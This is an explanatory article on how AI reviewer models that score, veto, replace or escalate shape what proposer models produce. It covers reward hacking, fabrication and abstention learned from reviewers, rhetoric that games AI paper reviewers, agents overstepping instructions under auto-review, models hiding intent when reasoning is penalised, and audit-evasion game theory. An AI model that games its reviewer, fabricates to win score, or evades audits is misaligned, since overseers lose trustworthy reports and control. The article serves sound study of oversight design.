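# How an AI reviewer's power to penalise or correct another model changes what that model proposes

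## What a reviewer model can do to a proposer

Many AI systems now put two language models on one task. One, the proposer, writes an answer, a plan or code. The other, the reviewer, checks that work and has some power over what happens to it. Developers add a reviewer because language models make errors and write faster than people can read. Review does catch errors, but it can also change what the proposer writes, since a model that trains or works under review may come to produce whatever passes. Some of these changes help the principal, the person or organisation whose goals the system should serve. A distortion is a change that the reviewer's power causes and that does not serve the principal.

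Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, built a small system of two models. The proposer receives a programming problem and either writes Python code or declines to answer. The reviewer reads the problem and the code, then either writes a single test that the code should fail if it has a bug, or lets the code pass. The researchers gave each of the five possible outcomes a value to the principal: 1.0 for correct code that the reviewer leaves alone, 0.5 for wrong code that it catches, 0.1 for declining to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm over correct code, and −1.0 for wrong code that the reviewer fails to catch. They treat these values more as a ranking than as measurements. The ranking places a caught error above declining to answer, which another principal might not do. With a good enough reviewer, this principal would therefore rather the proposer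 try and fail than decline.

### Six powers

What a verdict does depends on the powers that the developer attaches to it. In roughly rising order, a reviewer can:

- advise: it comments on the code, and the proposer or a person may ignore the comment;
- score: it gives the code a number, which the developer can use to rank several drafts or to train the proposer;
- penalise: a bad verdict costs the proposer reward in training, while the code itself stays as it was;
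- veto: the code does not run, or does not enter the project;
- replace: the reviewer's own version goes out in place of the proposer's;
- escalate: the case leaves both models and goes to a person, or to a slower and more reliable check.

The order is only rough because a penalty leaves the current code unchanged, but over thousands of training rounds it can change more code than any veto.

These powers are separate from the reviewer's skill. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) applied two rules to the same review responses. Under one, the reviewer's recommendation became the final decision whenever the software could parse it. Under the other, an evidence gate, it became final only with proof of a specific violation and a valid repair. The two rules often produced different final decisions. A developer therefore has to decide when the reviewer can overrule the proposer, as well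 as whether the reviewer is good enough.

### The direct route and the incentive route

A reviewer can change the system's output in two ways. The direct way is to alter or block a particular output. For example, if the proposer writes a sorting function that breaks on empty lists, the function fails the reviewer's test and never reaches the project. The proposer itself hasn't changed, so it would be just as likely to write the same bug if given the same problem again.

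On the incentive route, the proposer itself changes. Training can change it by adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the effect carries over into every later task. The prompt, which is the text the model reads before it answers, can also change it if that text includes notice of a review or of what the reviewer has just refused. This effect lasts only as long as the text remains in the prompt. Most powers can work by either route. A veto works directly when it stops a piece of code, and it also works as an incentive if the developer counts blocked code as a failure in training.

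This training is usually reinforcement learning. The proposer samples many answers to the same problem, a program or another model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the proposer's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Developers call a scoring model a reward model and typically train it on human judgements of quality. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers who want to train a model this way, states that the model must already succeed some of the time and that its scores must vary. If every answer scores the same, the algorithm has no basis for making some more probable than others.

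Agarwal and colleagues trained their models with Group-Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each answer's score with the average for its group. In an invented example, a model makes four attempts at a hard problem, writing three wrong programs and abstaining once. If a wrong program scores −1 and an abstention 0, the group average is −0.75. The abstention is 0.75 above the average and each wrong program is 0.25 below it, so the update makes abstaining more likely and wrong programs less likely. If wrong programs had also scored 0, the update would have changed nothing. The penalty has this effect without any instruction to be careful, and the update would be the same even if the model could have solved the problem on a fifth attempt.

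Agarwal and colleagues say a model has an incentive toward a behaviour only when the training signal locally raises the probability of that behaviour. They don't claim that the model reasons about reward. "Locally" means that each update changes the model slightly, among behaviours that already appear in its samples. A strategy that never appears gets no reinforcement, however high its reward would be. A game-theoretic prediction of what a rational proposer would do is therefore a hypothesis about where training will lead, and testing it requires running the training. When the reviewer influences the proposer through text added to its prompt, the matching test is whether that text makes a behaviour more probable while the weights stay fixed.

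### Counting gains and losses

Whether a reviewer is worth having comes down to a sum with four parts:

*Quality with review = quality without review + errors repaired − correct work spoiled ± the change in the proposer's own behaviour.*

Quality can be measured simply as the number of tasks in a fixed set that end in a correct result. Ali's experiment isolates the wrong choices a reviewer corrects and the right ones it spoils. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, each chose one of seven policies on each of 96 tasks. The right choice was the policy that best served the whole group while respecting a limit that protected one party. A separate call to the same model reviewed each choice and could replace it. The proposer's behaviour could not change in response, because no training took place and each choice was complete before the review began.

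| Proposer and reviewer | Correct without review | Repaired | Spoiled | Correct with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The Qwen reviewer overturned seven of the eight right answers it reviewed and corrected two of the 88 wrong ones. The Mistral reviewer overturned every right answer it reviewed, but still increased the number of right answers overall because it had so many wrong ones to correct. These counts are too small to rank the two models, and the tasks were ones that both mostly got wrong.

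The proposer's own change of behaviour is harder to see, as an invented example shows. Suppose a coding model gets 60 programs in 100 right on its own, and a reviewer repairs half of the wrong ones and spoils a tenth of the right ones. Review raises the total to 60 + 20 − 6 = 74. After training with this reviewer, suppose the model writes only 50 correct first drafts. The reviewer repairs 25 programs and spoils 5, so the total is 50 + 25 − 5 = 70. The model writes ten fewer correct drafts, but the principal ends up with only four fewer correct programs because the reviewer makes up for the other six.

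Someone who looks only at finished programs would see a system that still does much better than the model alone, and would probably not look for a problem. Finding the loss requires comparing the proposer's raw drafts with and without the reviewer. The reviewer's ability to make up for worse drafts also allows the rescue effect, in which a proposer takes more risk or less care because the reviewer will stop or repair bad proposals. The behavioural term can also be positive. If the proposer's first drafts rose to 70, the total would be 78.

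A count of correct results is too coarse for a reviewer that can only veto, because blocking a bad program replaces a harmful outcome with a useless one without producing a good program. For such a reviewer, the principal needs something like the five-way ranking above, which ranks a caught error well above an undetected one and a false alarm well below correct code left alone.

### Powers that reviewers hold today

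During training, a reviewer can penalise a proposer by giving its answers low scores. OpenAI's developer platform has offered "graders" that return a number from 0 to 1, which is used as the reward. A grader can be a simple text comparison, a Python program or another language model. OpenAI is now retiring graders from its evaluation and fine-tuning services. Microsoft describes a similar service for OpenAI's o4-mini model, in which the customer supplies a reference answer for each question and chooses a grader, possibly a model, to score the attempts.

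OpenAI's coding team keeps the scorer it uses in training separate from the reviewer it ships. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that a reward model may be over-sensitive, because its job is to catch as many mistakes as possible, and that it can use extra information about the task. A reviewer for working programmers has to guess their intentions and must avoid false alarms, or people will switch it off. Trębacz and colleagues add that a proposer that over-optimises for the training reward may learn "overly cautious or stylised outputs", but they present this as a risk and don't measure it.

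AI reviewers have mostly just advised on code once it is written, but some gained more power during 2026. They review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code that usually need someone's approval before they go in. Anthropic's reviewer comments on pull requests but cannot approve them, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. After the company began using the reviewer, the share of its own pull requests that drew substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. According to GitHub's earlier documentation, its Copilot reviewer's reviews neither counted as approvals nor blocked a change. In late August, GitHub (2026) extended the reviewer to pull requests that bots open automatically, including those from Copilot's own coding agent. Days later, GitHub began allowing administrators to count Copilot's approval toward the number that a project requires,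 according to its *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and any new change to the code cancels the approval.

Some deployed reviewers also replace the proposer's work with their own. Cursor's *Bugbot Autofix* writes repairs for the problems it finds, and users can set it to push them directly into the proposed change without anyone checking them first. Cursor reports that over 35% of Autofix's repairs are merged. Outside programming, Microsoft's Critique feature uses a GPT model to draft a research report and Claude, a rival company's model, to revise it before the user sees anything.

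OpenAI's reviewer, which only advises, comments on 36% of the pull requests that its Codex agent writes unaided, and 46% of those comments lead to a code change, compared with 53% for comments on human work. A code change isn't necessarily a repair, but Trębacz and colleagues report, without giving a number, that fewer merged changes now need later bug fixes. They decide whether a comment is worth making by multiplying the chance that it is right by the loss it would prevent, then subtracting both the human time needed to check it and the chance that it is wrong times the damage of a false alarm. This is close to repairs minus spoiled work, with human time also subtracted. The formula takes the code under review as given, so it doesn't account for changes in how the proposer writes.

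A reviewer's strongest routine power is to veto actions. Coding agents run commands as well as write code, and some commands delete files or send data elsewhere. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and must ask before it acts outside it. People used to answer those requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second model answers them. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer path, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

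Since August 14, 2026, new sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code agent on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", where a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) takes over most approvals. Much of the case for the switch rests on an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one permission prompt had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they were working in a mock environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic sells the product it was evaluating. The classifier did worse in Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent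 had overstepped its instructions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

Both systems escalate after repeated denials. Claude Code returns to human approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Codex users can authorise one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry and may deny it again if the policy doesn't let users authorise that kind of action.

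Both companies also try to influence the agent through its prompt. When the reviewer denies an action, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround. It may continue only if it finds a materially safer approach, and otherwise must stop and ask. Claude Code sends a similar message. Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex finds an acceptable way forward after more than half of its denials, and that they watch for attempts to game the reviewer. Neither company reports what the same agents do after a denial with no explanation or instruction, so the effect of the instruction can't be separated from the effect of the denial itself. Nor does either report whether agents propose fewer or more dangerous actions when they know a reviewer will check them.

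## Proposers learn to supply what the reviewer scores

Researchers know more about how proposers change in training than about how deployed agents change under review, because they can train the same model against several reviewers and compare the results. Most of this work studies reviewers that only give a score, and the score usually covers just part of what the principal wants. If a reviewer gives points for code that passes its tests but none for readability, training will tend to make the model's code harder to read, because writing readable code takes effort and adds nothing to the score.

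### Why effort moves to what the score covers

Economists call this the multitask problem. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed it in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), their paper on how to pay people whose jobs have several parts. If an employer can measure only some of the parts, a bonus for those draws effort away from the others. Paying teachers by test results, for example, gives them a reason to neglect whatever isn't on the test.

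Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the argument to models. They treat the quality of an answer as a list of separate dimensions, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity, only some of which affect the reviewer's score. The proposer has a limited budget of effort (for a model, computation) to divide among them, and each extra unit spent on a dimension improves it by less than the unit before. The division depends on how much weight each dimension carries in the proposer's behaviour:

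*scored dimension: λ × the reviewer's weight + (1 − λ) × the principal's weight*

*unscored dimension: (1 − λ) × the principal's weight*

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the proposer's behaviour that follows the score. The rest follows what the principal wants, to the extent that the proposer has already learned it. An unscored dimension keeps only 1 − λ of its weight, because the score adds none, so the proposer puts less effort into it than the principal would choose.

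As an invented example, suppose an answer has two equally important dimensions, accuracy and presentation, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The proposer has 100 units of effort. The principal prefers an even split, which gives a total quality of 14.1, but the reviewer scores only presentation, with the same weight the principal gives it. If λ is 0.5, the proposer spends 80 units on presentation and 20 on accuracy, and total quality drops to 13.4. If λ is 0.9, it spends 99 on presentation and 1 on accuracy, and total quality drops to 10.9. In both cases, the reviewer's score rises because presentation improves, even though the answer is worse overall.

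The proposer can also overdo a scored dimension if the reviewer weights it more heavily than the principal does. Wang and Huang divide the proposer's weight on each dimension by the principal's weight and call the result a distortion index. An index above 1 means the proposer overdoes that dimension. In their example, training produces padding if reviewers tend to score length highly and the principal prefers brevity. They suggest calculating the index before a model goes into use, since developers can inspect a reward model in a way that employers can't inspect a manager's judgement. They haven't tried this, and the paper contains no experiment.

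Wang and Huang prove that some loss exists whenever the score has influence and leaves something out. This is narrower than their conclusion that no training method or evaluation design escapes the problem. They don't prove that the loss is large, and in the example with λ at 0.5 it was only 5%. They also accept that effort spent on a scored dimension can benefit an unscored one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

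One objection is that a reviewer could judge the whole answer and return one overall score. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives the proposer only one direction in which to improve. But following that score would lead to exactly the answer the principal wants if it weighted every dimension as the principal does, so the problem arises only when the weights are wrong. A proof can't establish how wrong a particular reviewer's weights are.

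One reason to expect the weights to get worse as models use more tools is that every pair of tools can interact, and each interaction is another thing that can go well or badly. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, but developers' evaluation effort is unlikely to grow that fast.

Computer scientists usually call these problems reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the term, in which optimising an imperfect score leads to poor performance on the true goal. They proved that, across all of a model's possible randomised behaviours, this can be ruled out only if either the score or the goal rates every behaviour the same. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes neglect of unmeasured quality, exploitation of learned scores, cheating on visible tests and tampering with evaluation software,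 and argues against combining them into one rate. The experiments below concern learned scores.

### Measuring the unearned part of a score

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a testbed to measure how much of a proposer's rising score reflects better answers. They take the word "rent" from economics, where it can mean income that a firm gains from favourable regulation without producing anything more of value. In their analogy, the proposer is the firm and the reviewer is its regulator.

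Wang and colleagues used small open models from three families: Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. They first trained every proposer on the same data to hold ordinary conversations. For the reviewers, they adapted models from the same families to return a score instead of text, and trained them on pairs of answers in which one was better. With equal training data, the Qwen reviewer picked the better answer in 86.6% of new pairs, compared with 79.7% for Llama and 78.6% for OLMo. This gap in reviewer skill could have caused differences between the proposers, so they cut the Qwen reviewer's training data from 20,000 pairs to 3,000, and chose a Qwen and a Llama reviewer that were each right on 79.8% of pairs.

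The standard of quality was the average score of two much larger reward models, called the gold reward. Their scores had also determined which answer was labelled better in the pairs used to train the small reviewers. The two gold models agreed with each other on 91.4% of a set of test pairs, and two judge models from an unrelated family agreed with the gold reward on about 86%.

Wang and colleagues then trained a Qwen proposer and a Llama proposer against each of the two reviewers, with three runs for each of the four pairings. Each run had 600 steps, and at each step the proposer wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts. A further penalty discouraged large departures from the proposer's starting behaviour. The researchers used the OLMo models only in a simpler test called best-of-n, in which the proposer writes many answers, the one the reviewer scores highest is selected, and no weights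 change.

With both scores on a common scale, measured in standard deviations, the definitions are:

*rent = reviewer's score − gold reward*

*capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward ÷ gain in reviewer's score)*

For example, if training raises the reviewer's score by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the capture index is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and 40% of the score gain is rent. An index of 0 means the whole gain is real, and an index above 1 means the answers got worse while their scores rose.

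By the end of training, the index was between 0.41 and 0.66, so 41% to 66% of the gain in score was rent. The index was higher for the Llama proposer under both reviewers. Wang and colleagues think this is because Llama was a weaker starting model, which left less real quality for training to add.

Most of the increase in the reviewer's score that did not reflect better quality came late in training. In one run of the Qwen proposer with the Qwen reviewer, the capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. The gold reward peaked at step 370 and then levelled off, while the reviewer's score kept rising. Stopping that run at step 370 would not have reduced quality, but a developer who could see only the reviewer's score would have had no reason to stop.

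The gold reward fell at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues credit the penalty on drift for limiting the fall, and an exploratory run with a weaker penalty did lose more than runs with stronger ones. Training against the imperfect score also helped overall. For the Qwen proposer and Qwen reviewer, the judge models preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on about 67% of ordinary prompts.

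Wang and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the answers and rescored them to find out what the rent consisted of. Removing headings and bullet points cut the rent by 35% in the all-Qwen pairing, but by at most 4% under the Llama reviewer, where lists of outside resources mattered slightly more. Length accounted for roughly 14% to 30% of the rent, although this estimate is correlational and overlaps with formatting. The Qwen proposer's answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens (word fragments) under the Llama reviewer. Features like these explain at most half of the rent.

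The formatting habit appeared only with training. In the all-Qwen pairing, formatting carried no rent at step 100 or in best-of-n, where the reviewer chose among answers the starting model had written. A developer who checks a reviewer by having it rank existing answers could therefore miss what a proposer will learn from it. Something similar may happen in larger models. In three public series of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, formatting became 15 to 24 percentage points more common during preference training, but this doesn't establish how much of the increase was rent.

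### Two equally accurate reviewers, two different habits

Neither small reviewer could check facts, so Wang and colleagues tested how their proposers answered two sets of factual questions. The first set covered about 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that don't exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest model should reply that it can't verify the item. The second set had 300 real questions with known answers.

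| Proposer | Reviewer in training | Capture index | Real questions: correct | Real questions: no answer | Nonexistent items: invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none (starting model) | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | none (starting model) | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 21% | 67% | 17% |
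| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reviewer scored confident, invented details about half to three-quarters of a standard deviation above honest uncertainty in the starting models' answers. Those models already invented details in 83% and 95% of cases, and after training with the reviewer they did so in 97% and 100%. Wang and colleagues describe this as learning to fabricate, but the reviewer mostly preserved a behaviour that a better reviewer would have trained away.

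The Llama reviewer changed its proposers far more. It favoured answers that looked diligent, such as those that explained how to look up a fact without stating it. Invented details became much rarer, so a developer who tested only for those would have seen an improvement. But the two proposers left 67% and 98% of real questions unanswered, although nobody had set a reward for abstention, and the share that the Llama proposer answered correctly fell from 35% to 2%.

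Both reviewers were equally accurate on ordinary pairs of answers, so this difference didn't show in their accuracy. It showed on questions without an answer, which were rare in the training prompts, so the proposers must have learned these habits on other material and carried them over.

The reviewer's initial scores would have helped predict how the proposer changed in some pairings, but not all. On the Llama starting model's answers, the Llama reviewer scored invented details 0.56 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. This suggested that its proposer would invent more, but its rate of invention fell from 95% to 30%, possibly because training produced a kind of answer that was rare at the start and scored higher than either. This is a problem for Wang and Huang's proposal to predict distortions before deployment, because a reviewer's preferences among the starting model's answers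 may not extend to the answers that emerge during training.

The pattern was different for sycophancy, or agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth. Wang and colleagues repeated the real questions with a hint such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong. Before training, the hint raised the share of answers choosing X by 57 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for Llama, counting only answers that chose either X or the right answer. After training, the effect was within 9 points of its starting value in every pairing.

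This happened because the reviewers scored sycophantic and truthful answers about the same, so training had no basis for favouring either. The gold reward for sycophantic answers was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower, so their rent was high, but producing more of them would not have raised the reviewers' score. Wang and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy would grow under a reviewer that scored agreement more highly. Wang and Huang expect this where human raters can't tell a pleasing falsehood from an unwelcome truth.

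Resistance to wrong hints didn't decline, although one might have expected it to under the multitask argument, since neither reviewer scored it. Correct answers to plain questions did decline in all four pairings. Perhaps resisting a hint takes no effort that the proposer could spend on something else, so the idea of a fixed budget doesn't apply.

These results come from models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with English prompts only, and much larger models know more facts and may respond differently. Training also used only one reviewer from each family. A second Llama reviewer, trained from another random starting point, might not favour diligence in the same way, so the contrast is weak evidence about Llama and Qwen models in general. The gold reward is itself a pair of models, and if it shares a weakness with a small reviewer, exploiting that weakness would count as real quality and the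 measured rent would be too low. Rent shrank when the reviewers had more training data, and also when Wang and colleagues audited some of the answers against the gold reward.

Some reviewers also score the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that penalising this reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent.

### Rewriting papers for AI reviewers

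Scientists have similar incentives when a language model reviews their papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI provided fully machine-written reviews alongside human ones in 2026. The essay *Equilibrium effects of LLM reviewing* illustrates what could follow. Suppose a borderline paper needs two favourable reviews out of three, and each human reviewer approves it with probability 50%. With three human reviewers, its chance of acceptance is also 50%. If a model replaces one of them and the author knows how to get its approval, the chance rises to 75%. If the model rejects the author's kind of work, the chance falls to 25%.

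The same model would review every paper, so authors couldn't hope for a more sympathetic reviewer next time. The essay's main argument is that comparing an AI reviewer with humans on existing papers isn't enough, because authors will write differently once they learn its preferences.

To test how easily a language model can raise a paper's AI review score, Baumann and colleagues gave a model the text of 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, along with an AI review of each. The model rewrote each paper in one attempt, with no human check and no new experiments, for about 25 cents. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewer, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a scale of 1 to 10. *Review Arcade* (2026) reports a separate test in which automated superficial edits raised the overall AI score of 36% of papers.

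A better-written paper may deserve a higher score, so the gain alone doesn't prove that anything went wrong. When Baumann and colleagues looked at which words had changed, they found more hedges such as "may" and more emphatic words such as "robust". Most of the model's more substantive edits were interpretations that the results didn't support. This is good evidence that the science hadn't improved, though some papers may have become easier to read. The papers' openings also became more alike, by 6.5% on a similarity measure.

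Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, separated the effects of different kinds of edit. Two models rewrote 120 ICLR papers along six aspects of style, pushing each in both directions, with instructions to leave the methods, results and meaning alone. Five AI reviewers then scored every version. The average changes, in points on the conference's rating scale, were:

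| Aspect of style | Pushed up | Pushed down |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the paper's favourable comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Boldness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of the language | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Cautious authors lose more on novelty and breadth than bold ones gain, so these reviewers may penalise researchers for claiming no more than their evidence supports. The result also suggests that something other than the extra hedges raised the scores of Baumann and colleagues' rewritten papers.

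Combining all six upward pushes raised scores by an average of 0.38 points when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but by only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did. The effect also differed between reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, lowered its scores on average after GPT-5.5's combined rewrites but raised them after Opus 4.8's. Showing the rewriting model a review of its first attempt helped no more than asking it for a second attempt. The AI review that Baumann and colleagues supplied may therefore have contributed little to the gains they found.

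After rewriting, low scores generally rose and high scores fell. Li and colleagues point out that part of this may be chance, since a paper with an unluckily low score will probably score higher on a second review whatever its author changes. Most of their comparisons used a single AI review of each version, and all of the papers came from one conference.

They also told the reviewers to demand concrete evidence and not to reward presentation. This lowered the average score of rewritten papers from 6.3 to 4.9, but didn't make the reviewers consistently less sensitive to style. The gap between papers that stressed their favourable comparisons and papers that played them down grew from 0.46 points to 0.72.

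None of these rewriting models was trained on the reviewers' scores, so the experiments show which features the reviewers favour and what a prompted model can gain from them without training. In Wang and colleagues' testbed, some of the most highly rewarded habits appeared only after hundreds of training steps, so a model trained on a reviewer's scores might well gain more.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models how authors divide their effort between sound work and polish. Reviewers verify a paper's claims with probability *q* and otherwise judge it by appearances, in which case each unit of polish earns γ. The author adds sound work until another unit would return no more than a unit of polish, which returns (1 − *q*) × γ on average.

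In an invented example, the return on sound work starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 as the author puts all available effort into it. If γ is 0.8 and reviewers verify half of all papers, polish returns 0.4, and the author puts 60% of the effort into sound work. If they verify only a tenth, polish returns 0.72 and the share falls to 28%. If a language model then makes polish more effective, raising γ to 1.2, polish returns 1.08, which is more than sound work ever does, and the author stops doing sound work. You et al. present this collapse as the default outcome for peer review as machine-written claims multiply. Whether it happens depends heavily on γ, and the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 suggests that γ varies a great deal with the tool an author uses.

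Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, concludes instead that authors polish their papers less when human reviewers hand the job to AI. In this model, polish works only on reviewers who read the paper, and a machine-written report is assumed to be pure noise, unaffected by the paper's style. The AI reviewers that Baumann, Li and their colleagues tested did respond to style, so authors who expect such a reviewer would have good reason to keep polishing, with the AI's preferences in mind.

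## Penalties: how likely, how large, and who inspects

A penalty's effect on the proposer depends on how large and how likely it is. If the reviewer checks every answer, the proposer can avoid the risk of a penalty only by declining to answer.

### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A proposer that is right with probability *p* earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* on average by answering. This is more than 0 only if

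*p > L ÷ (1 + L)*

| Loss for a wrong answer (L) | Answering pays above this confidence | The same, if the reviewer also rejects one right answer in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 56% |
| 3 | 75% | 83% |
| 9 | 90% | never |

When a test doesn't penalise wrong answers, even a blind guess is worth making. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests is therefore training it to guess.

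Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the question. For example, the instructions could say to answer only if more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points. (For a 75% threshold they print a loss of 2, but their formula gives 3, as in the table.) Without a stated penalty, the model has no basis for deciding how cautiously to answer. Evaluators can also raise a stated threshold and check whether the model answers less often and makes fewer errors.

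The right-hand column of the table assumes that the reviewer also rejects a share *f* of right answers and imposes the same loss on them. This raises the required confidence by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). If the loss is 9 and the reviewer rejects one right answer in ten, a proposer that is certain to be right earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 on average, which is no better than declining. A heavy penalty from an imperfect reviewer can therefore lead a proposer to decline even when it has the right answer.

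The best penalty also depends on how often the reviewer catches wrong answers. Agarwal and colleagues' programming task values correct code at 1, a caught error at 0.5, declining at 0.1 and an undetected error at −1. With these values, and assuming no false alarms, the principal would want a proposer with no reviewer to answer whenever its confidence is above 55%. With a reviewer that catches half of all errors, the threshold drops to 28%. If the reviewer catches more than about 73% of errors, the principal would prefer an attempt to an abstention at any level of confidence. A penalty that suits a proposer working alone would therefore make it too cautious when paired with a good reviewer.

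These thresholds all assume that the proposer can tell its likely successes from its likely failures. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. If each failure loses 3 points, a proposer that can tell them apart answers only the easy ones and earns an average of 0.3 points across all problems. A proposer that can't tell them apart would lose an average of 1 point per problem by answering everything, so it does best to decline everything, including the easy problems it would usually get right.

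### A fixed chance of inspection

Checking every answer can take a lot of work, so a principal may prefer to audit only some of them and penalise any violations it finds. The standard theory comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), in which an offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught.

Agarwal and colleagues apply this to a proposer that can gain extra reward, which they write as Ω, from a misaligned answer, such as one that is persuasive but wrong. They assume this gain rather than measure it, on the grounds that training on human ratings can favour plausible falsehoods. The penalty is the difference between the reward for an aligned answer and the reward after an audit exposes a misaligned one. Misbehaviour stops paying when

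*audit rate × penalty > Ω*

If a proposer gains 0.5 by misbehaving and the reviewer always audits 30% of answers, a penalty of 1 gives an expected loss of 0.3, which is too small to deter it. A penalty of 2 raises the expected loss to 0.6, so the proposer does better by behaving.

Auditing 3% of answers with a penalty of 20 would give the same expected loss of 0.6 with a tenth as many audits. Since a developer can set any penalty without using extra resources, the theory seems to imply that audits should be very rare and penalties enormous.

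*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) is about people who apply for something like a loan and can either improve their qualifications or fake them. In its example, earning a credential costs an applicant 0.6 and faking a statement of assets costs 0.2, but an applicant caught faking loses a further 2. With a 5% chance of detection, faking costs 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes. With a 40% chance, it costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

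In the example, applicants stop faking once the detection rate reaches 20%. Checking more than this deters no more fakers but wrongly flags more honest applicants. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that, when these errors are counted, total welfare is highest at the level of auditing that just deters faking.

They also find that, to reach that level, a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties with little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties with more detection. A similar conflict could arise in training if a developer measures only how many wrong answers a penalty removes, and not how many right answers the proposer stops giving.

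### A reviewer with rewards of its own

The 30% audit rate above was a commitment, because the reviewer kept to it whatever the proposer did. A reviewer that learns from rewards may audit less once it stops finding anything. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game.

In Agarwal and colleagues' version, the reviewer earns a reward for catching a misaligned answer, loses some reward for every audit, and loses a further amount if the audited answer turns out to be aligned. If these amounts are 1, 0.2 and 0.6, the reviewer gains 0.8 by auditing a misaligned answer and loses 0.8 by auditing an aligned one. It therefore gains from auditing, on average, only when more than half of the answers are misaligned.

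The proposer still gains 0.5 from misbehaving. With a penalty of 1, misbehaviour pays only while the reviewer audits fewer than half of the answers. In equilibrium, neither model can do better by changing its behaviour, which requires

*share of aligned answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)*

*audit rate = Ω ÷ penalty*

With these numbers, the audit rate and the aligned share are both 0.5. The penalty appears only in the formula for the audit rate, so doubling it halves the audit rate and doesn't change the proposer's behaviour. If the heavier penalty pushed the aligned share above half, auditing would lower the reviewer's reward, and the reviewer would audit less until misbehaviour was again the more rewarding choice for the proposer.

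| Reviewer | Penalty | Audit rate | Aligned answers | Misaligned answers that no audit catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts its audits | 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Adjusts its audits | 2 | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Always audits 30% | 1 | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Always audits 30% | 2 | 30% | 100% | 0% |

The last column is a share of all answers. With the adjusting reviewer, the heavier penalty leads to fewer audits but lets more misaligned answers through. Changing the reviewer's own rewards does raise the aligned share. For example, doubling its reward for catching a misaligned answer raises the share from 50% to 69%.

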